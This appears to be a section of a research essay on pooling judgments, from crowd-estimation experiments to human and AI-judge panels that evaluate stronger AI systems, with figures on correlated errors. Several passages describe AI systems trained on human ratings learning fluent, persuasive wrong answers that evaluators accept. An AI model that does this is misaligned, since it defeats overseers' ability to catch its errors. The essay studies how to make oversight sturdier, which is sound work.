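Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. In a balanced group, opposite political leanings can cancel out even though half the members share each one. Allen and colleagues point out that this canceling depends on the two American parties being about the same size. They warn that elsewhere a majority might endorse falsehoods about a minority.

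In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 online workers. The questions ranged from the species of a tree to the year a film came out. On a single question, the crowd's answer was on average more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over the 20 questions on a subject, the crowd beat about 85% of individuals. Its main advantage was consistency, since even the best individuals occasionally did very badly.

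### Who should be in the group

Pooling can also help people with some training match specialists. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined diagnoses that doctors and medical students had made independently for online cases. Groups of two were more accurate than individual doctors, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists.

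But a group can do worse than its best member. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, combined doctors' diagnoses by taking either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's. The group tended to beat its best doctor when the doctors were about equally accurate, but did worse than the best doctor when their accuracy varied more. Both rules gave similar results. The jury theorems predict this pattern for the majority rule, since two weaker voters can overrule a stronger one.

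The finding is useful in mammography, where two doctors often read the same scan independently. *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's account of the research, recommends considering doctors' accuracy when forming such groups. A hospital can do this only if it knows how accurate each doctor is, and the researchers planned to study how to find that out quickly. An AI developer would also need to find out how accurate each evaluator is.

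Allen and colleagues found that selecting group members mattered less in bigger groups. They formed groups only from people who scored above the median on political knowledge, or on a test of whether people reason carefully or go with their first intuition. These groups needed only about half as many members as ordinary ones to reach the level of agreement between fact-checkers, but with 26 members they did not do significantly better than ordinary groups.

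### Questions that most people get wrong

An obvious improvement on an equal vote is to give more weight to people who are sure of their answer. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested this with pairs of people who never met. Each person answered questions alone and said how confident they were. For each question, Koriat then used the more confident person's answer.

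Choosing the more confident of two people's answers worked on ordinary questions. Sixty students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. Within pairs of students, the better student was right 78.4% of the time on area, while the more confident answer was right 81.4% of the time. On population, the figures were 79.7% and 82.0%.

Koriat then asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many pairs that mislead most people. Where most people were right, choosing the more confident of two people's answers raised accuracy from 82.5%, the better person's score, to 85.9%. Where most people were wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 19.9%, which was below even the weaker person's score. Choosing the less confident answer worked better on those questions, but it was right only 31.9% of the time.

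The results were similar in a test of general knowledge. On questions that most people got right, the average confidence was 81% among those who were right and 67% among those who were wrong. On questions that most people got wrong, it was 66% among those who were right and 71% among those who were wrong.

Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a common stock of clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind agree. Most of what people know about Sydney, for instance, suggests a capital city. Someone who picks Sydney over Canberra as Australia's capital has probably thought mainly of clues that favour it, while someone who picks Canberra may have thought of clues on both sides. Confidence therefore follows an answer's popularity, and indicates the truth only when the popular answer is right. This is why the surprisingly popular rule uses people's predictions of each other's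 votes instead of their confidence.

How much this matters depends on how often misleading questions come up. Koriat paired the countries at random, so those questions give some idea of how often confidence misleads when nobody has selected for difficulty. People disagreed on 167 of the 180 comparisons. On 150 of these, those who were right were more confident on average than those who were wrong, and on the other 17 they were less confident. In the test with lines and shapes, most people were wrong on 24 of 80 pairs, but Koriat chose that proportion after running an exploratory study to find out which pairs fooled people.

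### Seeing other people's answers

People in all of these experiments judged alone. Evaluators of an AI might instead see a running score or discuss an output before voting. Two well-known experiments on this kind of contact appear to contradict each other.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich, put them in groups of 12, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime. The students sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. They estimated each answer five times in a row, earning money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

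When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together. The error of the group's combined estimate fell slightly, but not significantly. Students also became more confident without good reason. An outsider who consulted the group after five rounds would have found a narrow range of confident answers, with the truth more often near the edge of the range.

An identity in the paper explains how people can converge without the group improving:

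$$(\text{error of the average})^2=\text{average squared error}-\text{variance of the estimates}.$$

Suppose the true number is 80 and three people guess 40, 60 and 80. Their squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 0, with a mean of about 667. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, about 267, leaves 400, which is the squared error of their average, 60. If they see each other's guesses and change them to 55, 60 and 65, the mean squared error falls to about 417 and the variance to about 17. The average is still 60, so it is no more accurate than before, and the closest individual guess is now 65 instead of 80.

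In Zurich, the students did share an error. Lorenz and colleagues combined their estimates using the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few enormous guesses, and the result was too low on all six questions. For example, the combined estimate for the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy was 338 kilometres, but the actual length is 734. People who see that most others also guess low have no reason to guess higher.

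Simoiu and colleagues also found that showing people the running consensus made the crowd less accurate than having them answer without seeing others' answers. Showing them the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference. The researchers note that many rating websites show users the consensus before they give their own rating.

### Discussing the answers

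Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

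The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete records. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 initial estimates from all 280 groups. The discussions must have reduced a systematic error in the crowd's estimates, because averaging 1,400 independent estimates already removes almost all random error.

Thinking about a question again did little without discussion. On the four questions that the groups had not discussed, the second round of estimates reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules for combining the members' first estimates, including taking the median and following the most confident person. The groups' answers were more accurate than any of these, so the groups were not merely averaging their guesses or ignoring the wildest ones. In a second experiment, with 100 students, participants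 said that they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments and reasoning together. They rated this description 7.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 or less for averaging their estimates.

Discussion made estimates within each group more alike, as seeing others' estimates did in Zurich, but it pushed different groups further apart. So combining one person's revised estimate from each of several groups gave 26% less error than combining the same number of estimates from complete groups. The combined estimates of five people from five different groups were more accurate than those of the whole auditorium before discussion.

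Both results can be right because the experiments differed in what people shared and how they were grouped. The students in Zurich saw numbers without reasons, so they could learn that their answers were unusual but not why they were wrong. In Buenos Aires, someone could point out that a storey is about three metres high and help the group improve its answer. The groups there were also separate, so a bad argument could mislead five people but not spread to the rest, and the errors of different groups could partly cancel. In Zurich, all 12 members saw the same information in every round, so there were no independent groups to average.

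In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of contact between people depends on how their first estimates are distributed and on how far influence is concentrated in a few of them. For instance, if most guesses are too low and a few influential people guess high, their influence can improve the average, but the same influence would make it worse if the crowd had started close to the truth.

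Discussion can make groups less accurate on questions with two possible answers. Simoiu and colleagues summarise a later experiment on perception and general knowledge, reported by Koriat (2015) in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*. Discussion made groups more accurate on questions where individuals did better than chance, and less accurate where they did worse. The questions in Buenos Aires may have been easier to reason about than the ones Koriat's participants got wrong. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where people can easily judge whether a proposed answer is correct.

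### From trivia to AI outputs

Some of these lessons should apply directly to people who check an AI's work. A developer can hide the running vote, record each judgment before any discussion, and keep discussion groups separate. The numbers transfer less well, because Snow and colleagues chose tasks that non-experts could learn easily. Their finding that four workers equal one expert is therefore weak evidence of how many laypeople could replace a lawyer.

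The questions in these experiments also differ from AI outputs in where they come from. Some are about facts, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower or the population of Spain, that nobody produced to mislead people or win their approval. Allen's articles are closer to AI outputs, since people who write misleading headlines often want readers to believe them. But the writers had not adjusted those headlines over thousands of rounds to please these particular raters.

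Koriat's test with lines and shapes may be the closest comparison to supervising AI. He measured which pairs fooled people and deliberately included many of them. Training on human ratings can unintentionally have a similar effect, since it favours wrong answers that evaluators accept. Confidence favoured the wrong answer on about one in ten of the randomly paired country questions, but that proportion could be much higher among the mistakes of a system trained to win approval. Giving confident evaluators more weight would then make the panel worse at catching those mistakes.

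Discussion is more promising, because the experiment in Buenos Aires suggests that it can reduce a shared error. Suppose the nine evaluators of the answer about Arthur split into three groups of three. Two of the nine know that the answer is wrong, and there is a 75% chance that they end up in different groups. If they do, and each can explain why Arthur's remark isn't hearsay and get the others to recognise that the explanation is right, two of the three groups will reject the answer and so will the panel. But if each gives way to the other two members of their group, all three groups will accept the answer, and a seven-to-two vote will become unanimous. The AI has also given the evaluators a fluent argument for the wrong answer before the discussion starts, whereas nobody gave one to the people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower.

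## Experiments with people judging AI answers beyond their knowledge

People evaluating a stronger AI usually see its answer, and often an explanation, before they judge it. Experiments that reproduce this situation have mostly measured individual accuracy, but we can often work out what pooling would do from their published figures.

### Questioning a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tested people on two kinds of multiple-choice question, each with four options. One kind came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other came from the timed reading test, in which participants had five minutes with a story too long to finish. For each task, four people answered 100 questions with an AI assistant, which they could question however they liked, and a different 100 without it.

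On the exam questions, the average participant was right 57% of the time alone and 75% with the assistant. On the reading test, the assistant raised accuracy from 49% to 77%. The assistant alone scored at most 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the reading test, so participants using it did better than both the assistant alone and participants working without it.

The researchers also pooled the four people's answers. Participants had rated their confidence in each answer from 25% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers treated each rating as the probability that the chosen option was correct and split the rest equally among the other three options. They then multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest product, counting certainty as 99% to avoid multiplying by zero. One confident person can therefore outweigh several hesitant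 ones. If three people choose B with 42% confidence and the fourth is certain of A, A's product is about 29 times B's.

The last column below is a rough calculation of what a simple vote would have achieved if the four people were equally able, made mistakes independently, and were equally likely to pick any of the wrong options when they did.

| Task | One person | Four people pooled | Four people, independent errors |
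|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no AI | 57% | 66% | 74% |
| Exam questions, with AI | 75% | 78% | 92% |
| Timed reading, no AI | 49% | 50% | 62% |
| Timed reading, with AI | 77% | 86% | 93% |

On the exam questions, pooling people's judgments improved results by nine points when they worked alone, but by only three when they had the assistant. We would expect this smaller gain if people who consult the same assistant repeat its mistakes.

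In the reading test, by contrast, pooling helped more when participants had the assistant. Nobody had read enough of the story for pooling to help much without it. When participants used the assistant, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. They may well have found different passages, which would have given them separate evidence instead of one shared opinion. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because each row covers only 100 questions and the percentages have a margin of error of roughly seven to ten points.

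The confidence ratings make the exam result look worse. On 84 of the 100 questions that people answered with the assistant, the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers therefore had maximum confidence. A developer who sent the other 16 questions to an expert would have found only six of the errors. On the reading test, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers had maximum confidence.

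The researchers left a different participant out of each task. Working alone, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the reading test. The remaining four people's pooled, unaided answers scored only 66% and 50%, so a single good evaluator was far more accurate than four weaker ones together. In a simple vote of all five, the good evaluator would have lost whenever three of the others agreed on a wrong answer.

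The researchers could not rule out cheating, but thought these two people were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. A developer recruiting evaluators for questions without known answers couldn't have recognised them, because the developer couldn't tell from the votes alone whether someone who keeps disagreeing with the others is an expert or careless.

### Deferring without evaluating

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study described sensible ways to question the assistant. They learned to trust it on facts more than on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation for each one. If this kind of questioning explained their success, it might also work on stronger systems.

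Gabriel Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and, in *Confirmation bias*, report a less encouraging pattern. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they did not consult the assistant at all. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on the reading test.

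The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. If the AI is right on 60% of the questions the person does not know, accepting its answers to those raises the score to 76%. These figures are made up but very close to the real ones.

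The transcripts do not prove that participants used this strategy. People presumably ask more questions about harder problems, so longer conversations could end in wrong answers more often even if questioning the assistant helped. But even the suggestion that participants used it weakens the original result as evidence about supervision, because the strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. If the AI knew everything its evaluators knew, they would have no answers of their own to add, and accepting its other answers would catch none of its errors.

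### When people know little that the AI does not

To test this, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, and received advice based on the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. The researchers had put the same questions directly to the model beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

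Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its original answer. A review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which *Confirmation bias* also summarises, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. People working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better.

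People did notice some of the errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model originally answered wrong, and the extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that 72 of them (about 38%) gave the right answer. This error detection rate is generous, because in 20 of those cases the model changed its mind and argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people either got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by piecing together what it told them. The other 12 included people who had no useful information and people who seem to have given the opposite answer to the one they intended.

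The overall score of 71% implies that participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. Suppose they judged independently and every answer of each kind was equally hard to judge. A majority vote of nine would then have the following effect:

| | One person | Nine people | Very many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong answers detected | 38% | 22% | 0% |
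| Overall accuracy | 71% | 79% | 75% |

With nine people, the vote would beat the model while catching fewer of its mistakes than one person does.

In reality, some of the model's mistakes were surely easier to spot than others. Participants saw 192 wrong answers from 48 questions, so about four people saw the wrong answer to each question. If everybody rejected the wrong answers to 18 questions and nobody rejected the other 30, the detection rate would still be 38%, and a panel of any size would catch the same 38%. The paper reports no pooled answers, but the effect of voting probably lies between these two cases, unless more than 18 of the wrong answers were recognisable to most people.

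### Twenty minutes of research

People in that experiment could consult only the model, so they had no outside facts to check it against. In their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK and let them use the internet. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. They could research some of the Lojban questions with a dictionary. For example, they had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word, and one of the two words means to shout or howl.

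Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from an early version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After revising their estimates, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question without using AI and gave final estimates. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

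GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After their research, participants with the extra guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The guidance was not very good. Experts who looked at the research questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More importantly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including its wrong ones. This also happened in a second wave of the study, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Participants' written explanations suggest why. One had researched a question about hearsay and concluded that the evidence met several exceptions to the rule. Another had looked for evidence against the answer, found none, and counted this as support, writing that there was "no information which specifically disputed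 the answer provided by AI".

That reasoning can fail because most of the statements in a wrong answer may be true. In the Arthur example, an evaluator can confirm within minutes that Arthur made his remark outside court and that the AI quotes Rule 801 accurately. But both points would be true whether the AI's conclusion was right or wrong, so they are no reason to trust that conclusion.

The research was somewhat useful, because participants' confidence rose clearly less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. A majority vote discards this information, since someone who is 60% sure and someone who is 95% sure both count as accepting the answer. A large panel's average confidence would measure the difference more precisely, and a developer could set aside answers that received less confidence than usual, even if most people accepted them. The developer would need some questions with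 known answers to choose the cutoff. Recchia and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

### How similar the evaluators' errors were

Everyone in the main study read the same explanation from GPT-4, knew that the model was usually right, and searched the same internet, so they probably made many of the same errors. The spread of their scores gives some idea of how much their errors overlapped.

If each person had a 74% chance of being right on every question, independently of everyone else, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 4 points for participants without the extra guidance. Scores can be that similar if most people get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. If everyone copied GPT-4, for example, they would all score exactly 75%.

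We can turn this into an estimate of the correlation between evaluators. Suppose people are equally able, and write $q$ for question-level accuracy. The variance of one person's score on 48 questions is the average of $q(1-q)$ divided by 48, so a standard deviation of 0.04 implies that

$$\overline{q(1-q)}\approx48\times0.04^2\approx0.077.$$

If $q$ were 0.74 on every question, this average would be $0.74\times0.26\approx0.192$. The correlation between two evaluators is therefore about

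$$r=1-\frac{0.077}{0.192}\approx0.6.$$

At that level, the 50 or so people in this group count as fewer than two independent votes. If they had erred independently, their majority vote would almost never have been wrong.

The estimate is rough. The published standard deviation is rounded, so the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. The researchers also gave half a mark to anyone who ended up at exactly 50%, which narrows the spread of scores and makes the correlation look higher than it was. Differences in ability widen the spread and make it look lower. For the group with guidance, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the same method gives a correlation of only about 0.1, but this figure is so uncertain that it is hard to compare with the first. Another analysis in the paper suggests that the questions mattered more than the people. In a statistical model of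 how much probability participants gave to the right answer, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between people.

Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average score was 73%, almost the same as the others', but individual scores varied three times as much as in the group without guidance. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, the results would fit with GPT-4's answers raising weak participants' scores and lowering strong participants' scores, bringing everyone closer to 75%.

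If so, there is a loss that the average score doesn't show. A method that identifies the most accurate people, such as weighting by test questions, could help a group that includes people capable of 90%, but it could help much less once everyone in the group has moved towards the AI's own accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4 without training it to persuade evaluators, so these results might be milder than those from a system that had learned to persuade. Fabien Roger (2024) proposed a harder test, in which an AI chooses an answer, argues for it, and receives a higher reward the more confident an evaluator is that the answer is right. This training would reward explanations whose checkable parts are all true.

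### Hearing both sides

Debate is one way to make evaluators consider that the AI may be wrong, because it shows them the opposing case. In the hearsay example, the second debater might point out that nobody offered Arthur's remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank, and an evaluator who could not have found that point may still recognise that it is correct.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported a negative result in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. *Confirmation bias* reports that judges in two later studies, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single expert or AI argues for one answer.

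How much this shows depends on how the consultant's answer is chosen. In those experiments, the organisers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and it was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 50%. In open consultancy, the AI defends whichever answer it would give in normal use. A judge who always believed GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' main study would have scored 75%, which is much harder for a debate to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than human judges with a leading model as an open consultant.

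The easier comparison, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, gives more weight to catching errors. If evaluators accept 82% of right answers and reject 38% of wrong ones, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5, their accuracy is 71% when the AI is right three-quarters of the time but only 60% when it is right half the time. Raising the error detection rate by 20 points would add 5 points to the first score and 10 to the second. The equal split is therefore better at detecting an improvement in supervision. But it also changes the evaluators' situation, because people who know that an AI is usually right have a good reason to believe it.

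Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate when the consultant was wrong half the time. If the same persuasive argument sways every judge, adding judges will not help.

The experiment with GPT-3.5 included a simple form of debate. Before talking to the model, half the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. On the questions the model had got wrong, the participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

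Improving accuracy on those questions could help a panel much more than one person. Suppose that hearing both sides raised each evaluator's chance of rejecting each wrong answer from 38% to 55%. One evaluator would catch 17 more errors in every 100. A majority vote of 101 independent evaluators would go from catching almost none to catching about 84, because each evaluator would now be more likely than not to reject each wrong answer. Debate and pooling could therefore work well together, but an experiment that tests one judge at a time might find only a modest benefit. We don't yet know whether debate can raise people's accuracy above one half on wrong answers they would normally accept. The judges' mistakes would also have to be mostly independent after they hear the same debate.

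### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The other approach is to withhold the AI's answer from evaluators until they have given their own. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguish between giving human raters an AI assistant and what they call hybridization, in which people and AI systems judge separately and a rule combines their verdicts. Hybridization prevents people from copying the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to combine human and AI judgments. One person and an AI answer a question separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The result is always the same as a majority vote of the AI and two people, but the second person has to answer only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

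The researchers applied the method to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos, telling true headlines from false ones, and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. For each case, they worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided with the AI, and compared this with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

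Separate judgments were more accurate on all ten sets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Four of the sets also included people who saw explanations of the AI's advice. Separate judgments were still clearly better in 11 of the 16 comparisons with these people, and worse in three.

The method won because advised people were too reluctant to change their answers. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong and their first answer was right. They kept their answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

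Out of 100 average cases, the AI was right in 21 disagreements and wrong in 13. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker settled about 15 of the 21 correctly, compared with 7 for advised people. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker settled only about 6 of the 13 correctly, compared with 10 for advised people. The gain was larger than the loss because the AI was right 77% of the time overall.

The loss matters more for supervision. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, separate judgment was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people who judged alone. If its advantages and disadvantages stayed the same size, separate judgment would beat advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, and its lead would grow as the AI improved. But it would still catch fewer of the AI's errors than advised people do. A hospital might accept this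 because it wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, but a developer who wants to know where a model fails would not.

These advised people behaved very differently from those in Recchia and colleagues' study, who moved towards GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. One likely reason is that people had some skill at most of Berger and colleagues' tasks. Dermatologists can form and defend an opinion about a skin lesion, whereas someone with no legal training has little reason to prefer their own guess about hearsay to a fluent explanation.

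The tiebreaker's results also show that people can share an AI's errors without seeing its answers. When the AI and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker was right 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues note that people and the AI tended to choose the same answer on the cases the AI got wrong. Keeping judgments separate prevents people from picking up errors from the AI, but a misleading case, such as a convincing fake video, can still deceive both.

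A short calculation shows how good people need to be for their votes to improve on the AI's own answer. Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$ and each person with probability $h$, all independently. The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people choose the opposite one. They correct a mistake with probability $(1-a)h^2$ and spoil a right answer with probability $a(1-h)^2$, so they improve on the AI only if

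$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Each person has to be right about 65% of the time if the AI is right 77% of the time, 81% if the AI is right 95%, and 91% if the AI is right 99%. The required accuracy is higher if shared errors make people worse on the cases that the AI gets wrong.

In one of the ten tasks, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By Berger and colleagues' formula for independent judgments, the AI combined with two such people would be right about 69% of the time, much worse than the AI alone. The three comparisons in which explained advice did better than separate judgment all came from this task.

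More skilled tiebreakers improve accuracy. In five of the datasets, the researchers divided people into three groups according to how well they did without AI. When the tiebreaker came from the best group, all three groups were more accurate than with AI advice, by 17 points for the weakest group and 6 for the strongest. When the tiebreaker came from the weakest group, all three were 1 to 3 points less accurate than with advice. Since most cases need no tiebreaker, an organisation could reserve its few experts for the disagreements, but they would then never see the cases in which the first person had made the same mistake as the AI.

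Bridgers and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule that relies on people for some questions and AI for others, depending on which is likely to judge better. Confidence could be one guide, but it would have been a poor one for Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, where the group made most of its errors with maximum confidence, although its members had already talked to the AI.

None of these experiments varied how many people judged the same AI answer. Bowman and colleagues pooled groups of four, and Berger and colleagues used at most two people alongside the AI. A developer could pool judgments on the Arthur question by asking nine people whether the remark is hearsay before showing them the AI's answer. Anyone who would have accepted that answer only because it quoted Rule 801 fluently might then get the question right. But people who share the courtroom-drama misconception about hearsay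 would reach the same wrong answer on their own, and the developer would count their votes as independent confirmation.

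## Experiments with weaker AI models in the evaluators' place

Experiments with people are slow. Recchia and colleagues needed 106 freelancers and several weeks to collect judgments on 48 questions. Many researchers therefore use AI models in place of human evaluators. A model can judge thousands of items cheaply, and a researcher can ask it the same question again with new instructions, which doesn't work with a person who remembers the first attempt. The researcher can also run several copies of one evaluator.

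Using models as evaluators also lets researchers control how much weaker the evaluator is than the AI it supervises. They can have a tiny model supervise a huge one, then vary the gap while holding everything else constant. With human evaluators, the gap depends on who is available and which AI systems exist. Substituting models for people assumes that weak models fail in roughly the ways that people do.

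### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Developers often use panels of AI judges to score other models' outputs, so it matters how often the judges make the same mistakes, whether or not they resemble people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test items came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled each one. In two of its sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one short text implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a pair of observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each set and counted the most common human label as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, which is closer to supervision because the judges picked the better of two AI responses.

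Kohli scored each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. The formula for correlated votes turns the average correlation into an effective number of votes. Kohli also simulated panels whose members erred as often as the real judges, on items of similar difficulty, but independently of each other.

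| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Majority of nine, if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, and pooling raised accuracy by 4.5 points. If the judges had been independent, pooling would have raised it by about 26 points. Kohli stresses that the panel barely matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member elsewhere. The average judge is a fairer comparison, because a developer without an answer key would not know which judge was best.

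All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since about 251 of the panel's 280 errors were on items where at least one judge dissented. A developer who sent every disputed item to an expert would catch 90% of the errors, but the expert would need to review 68% of the items.

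Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent of one another. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%. Choosing judges from different developers did not help either. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers, and a panel with only the best judge from each developer was worth 1.9 independent votes.

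More complex voting rules did little better than a plain majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's reliability without an answer key, scored slightly below the majority vote on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly above it on AlphaNLI (89.5%). Weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers gave 72.2% on MNLI. We would expect both results if the judges who share an error are also reliable elsewhere, as in the example of the seven evaluators and the hearsay answers.

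The problem persists with newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on the three ChaosNLI tasks. By the same measure, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth on each task. These figures imply average correlations between 0.43 and 0.49. The panel included several versions of some developers' models, which may have raised the correlation a little.

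### The comparison with human annotators

Kohli estimated the value of a human panel by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 that people had given. These simulated panels were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The implied correlations range from 0.08 to 0.16, so an unlimited number of such annotators would be equivalent to between about 6 and 12 independent votes, compared with about 3 for an unlimited number of models like Kohli's.

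This comparison favours people, because their own most common answer defines what is correct. An error that most people share therefore counts as the right answer, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. A quiz on state capitals scored this way would accept Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. The result shows that the models depart from popular opinion in similar ways, but not that people share fewer mistakes.

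Li and colleagues avoid choosing one correct label. They ask how closely the models' votes reproduce the whole spread of human answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people label an item "neutral", 30 "implied" and 10 "contradicted". If we use one randomly chosen person's label as an estimate of this spread, the expected squared error is

$$1-(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2)=0.54,$$

and with $m$ people it falls to $0.54/m$. On MNLI, one person's label has an expected error of about 0.454 averaged over all items, while the 32 models' votes have an error of 0.197. The models therefore do as well as $0.454/0.197\approx2.3$ people. The figures for SNLI and AlphaNLI are about 3.8 and 3.4. If further models resembled these 32, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

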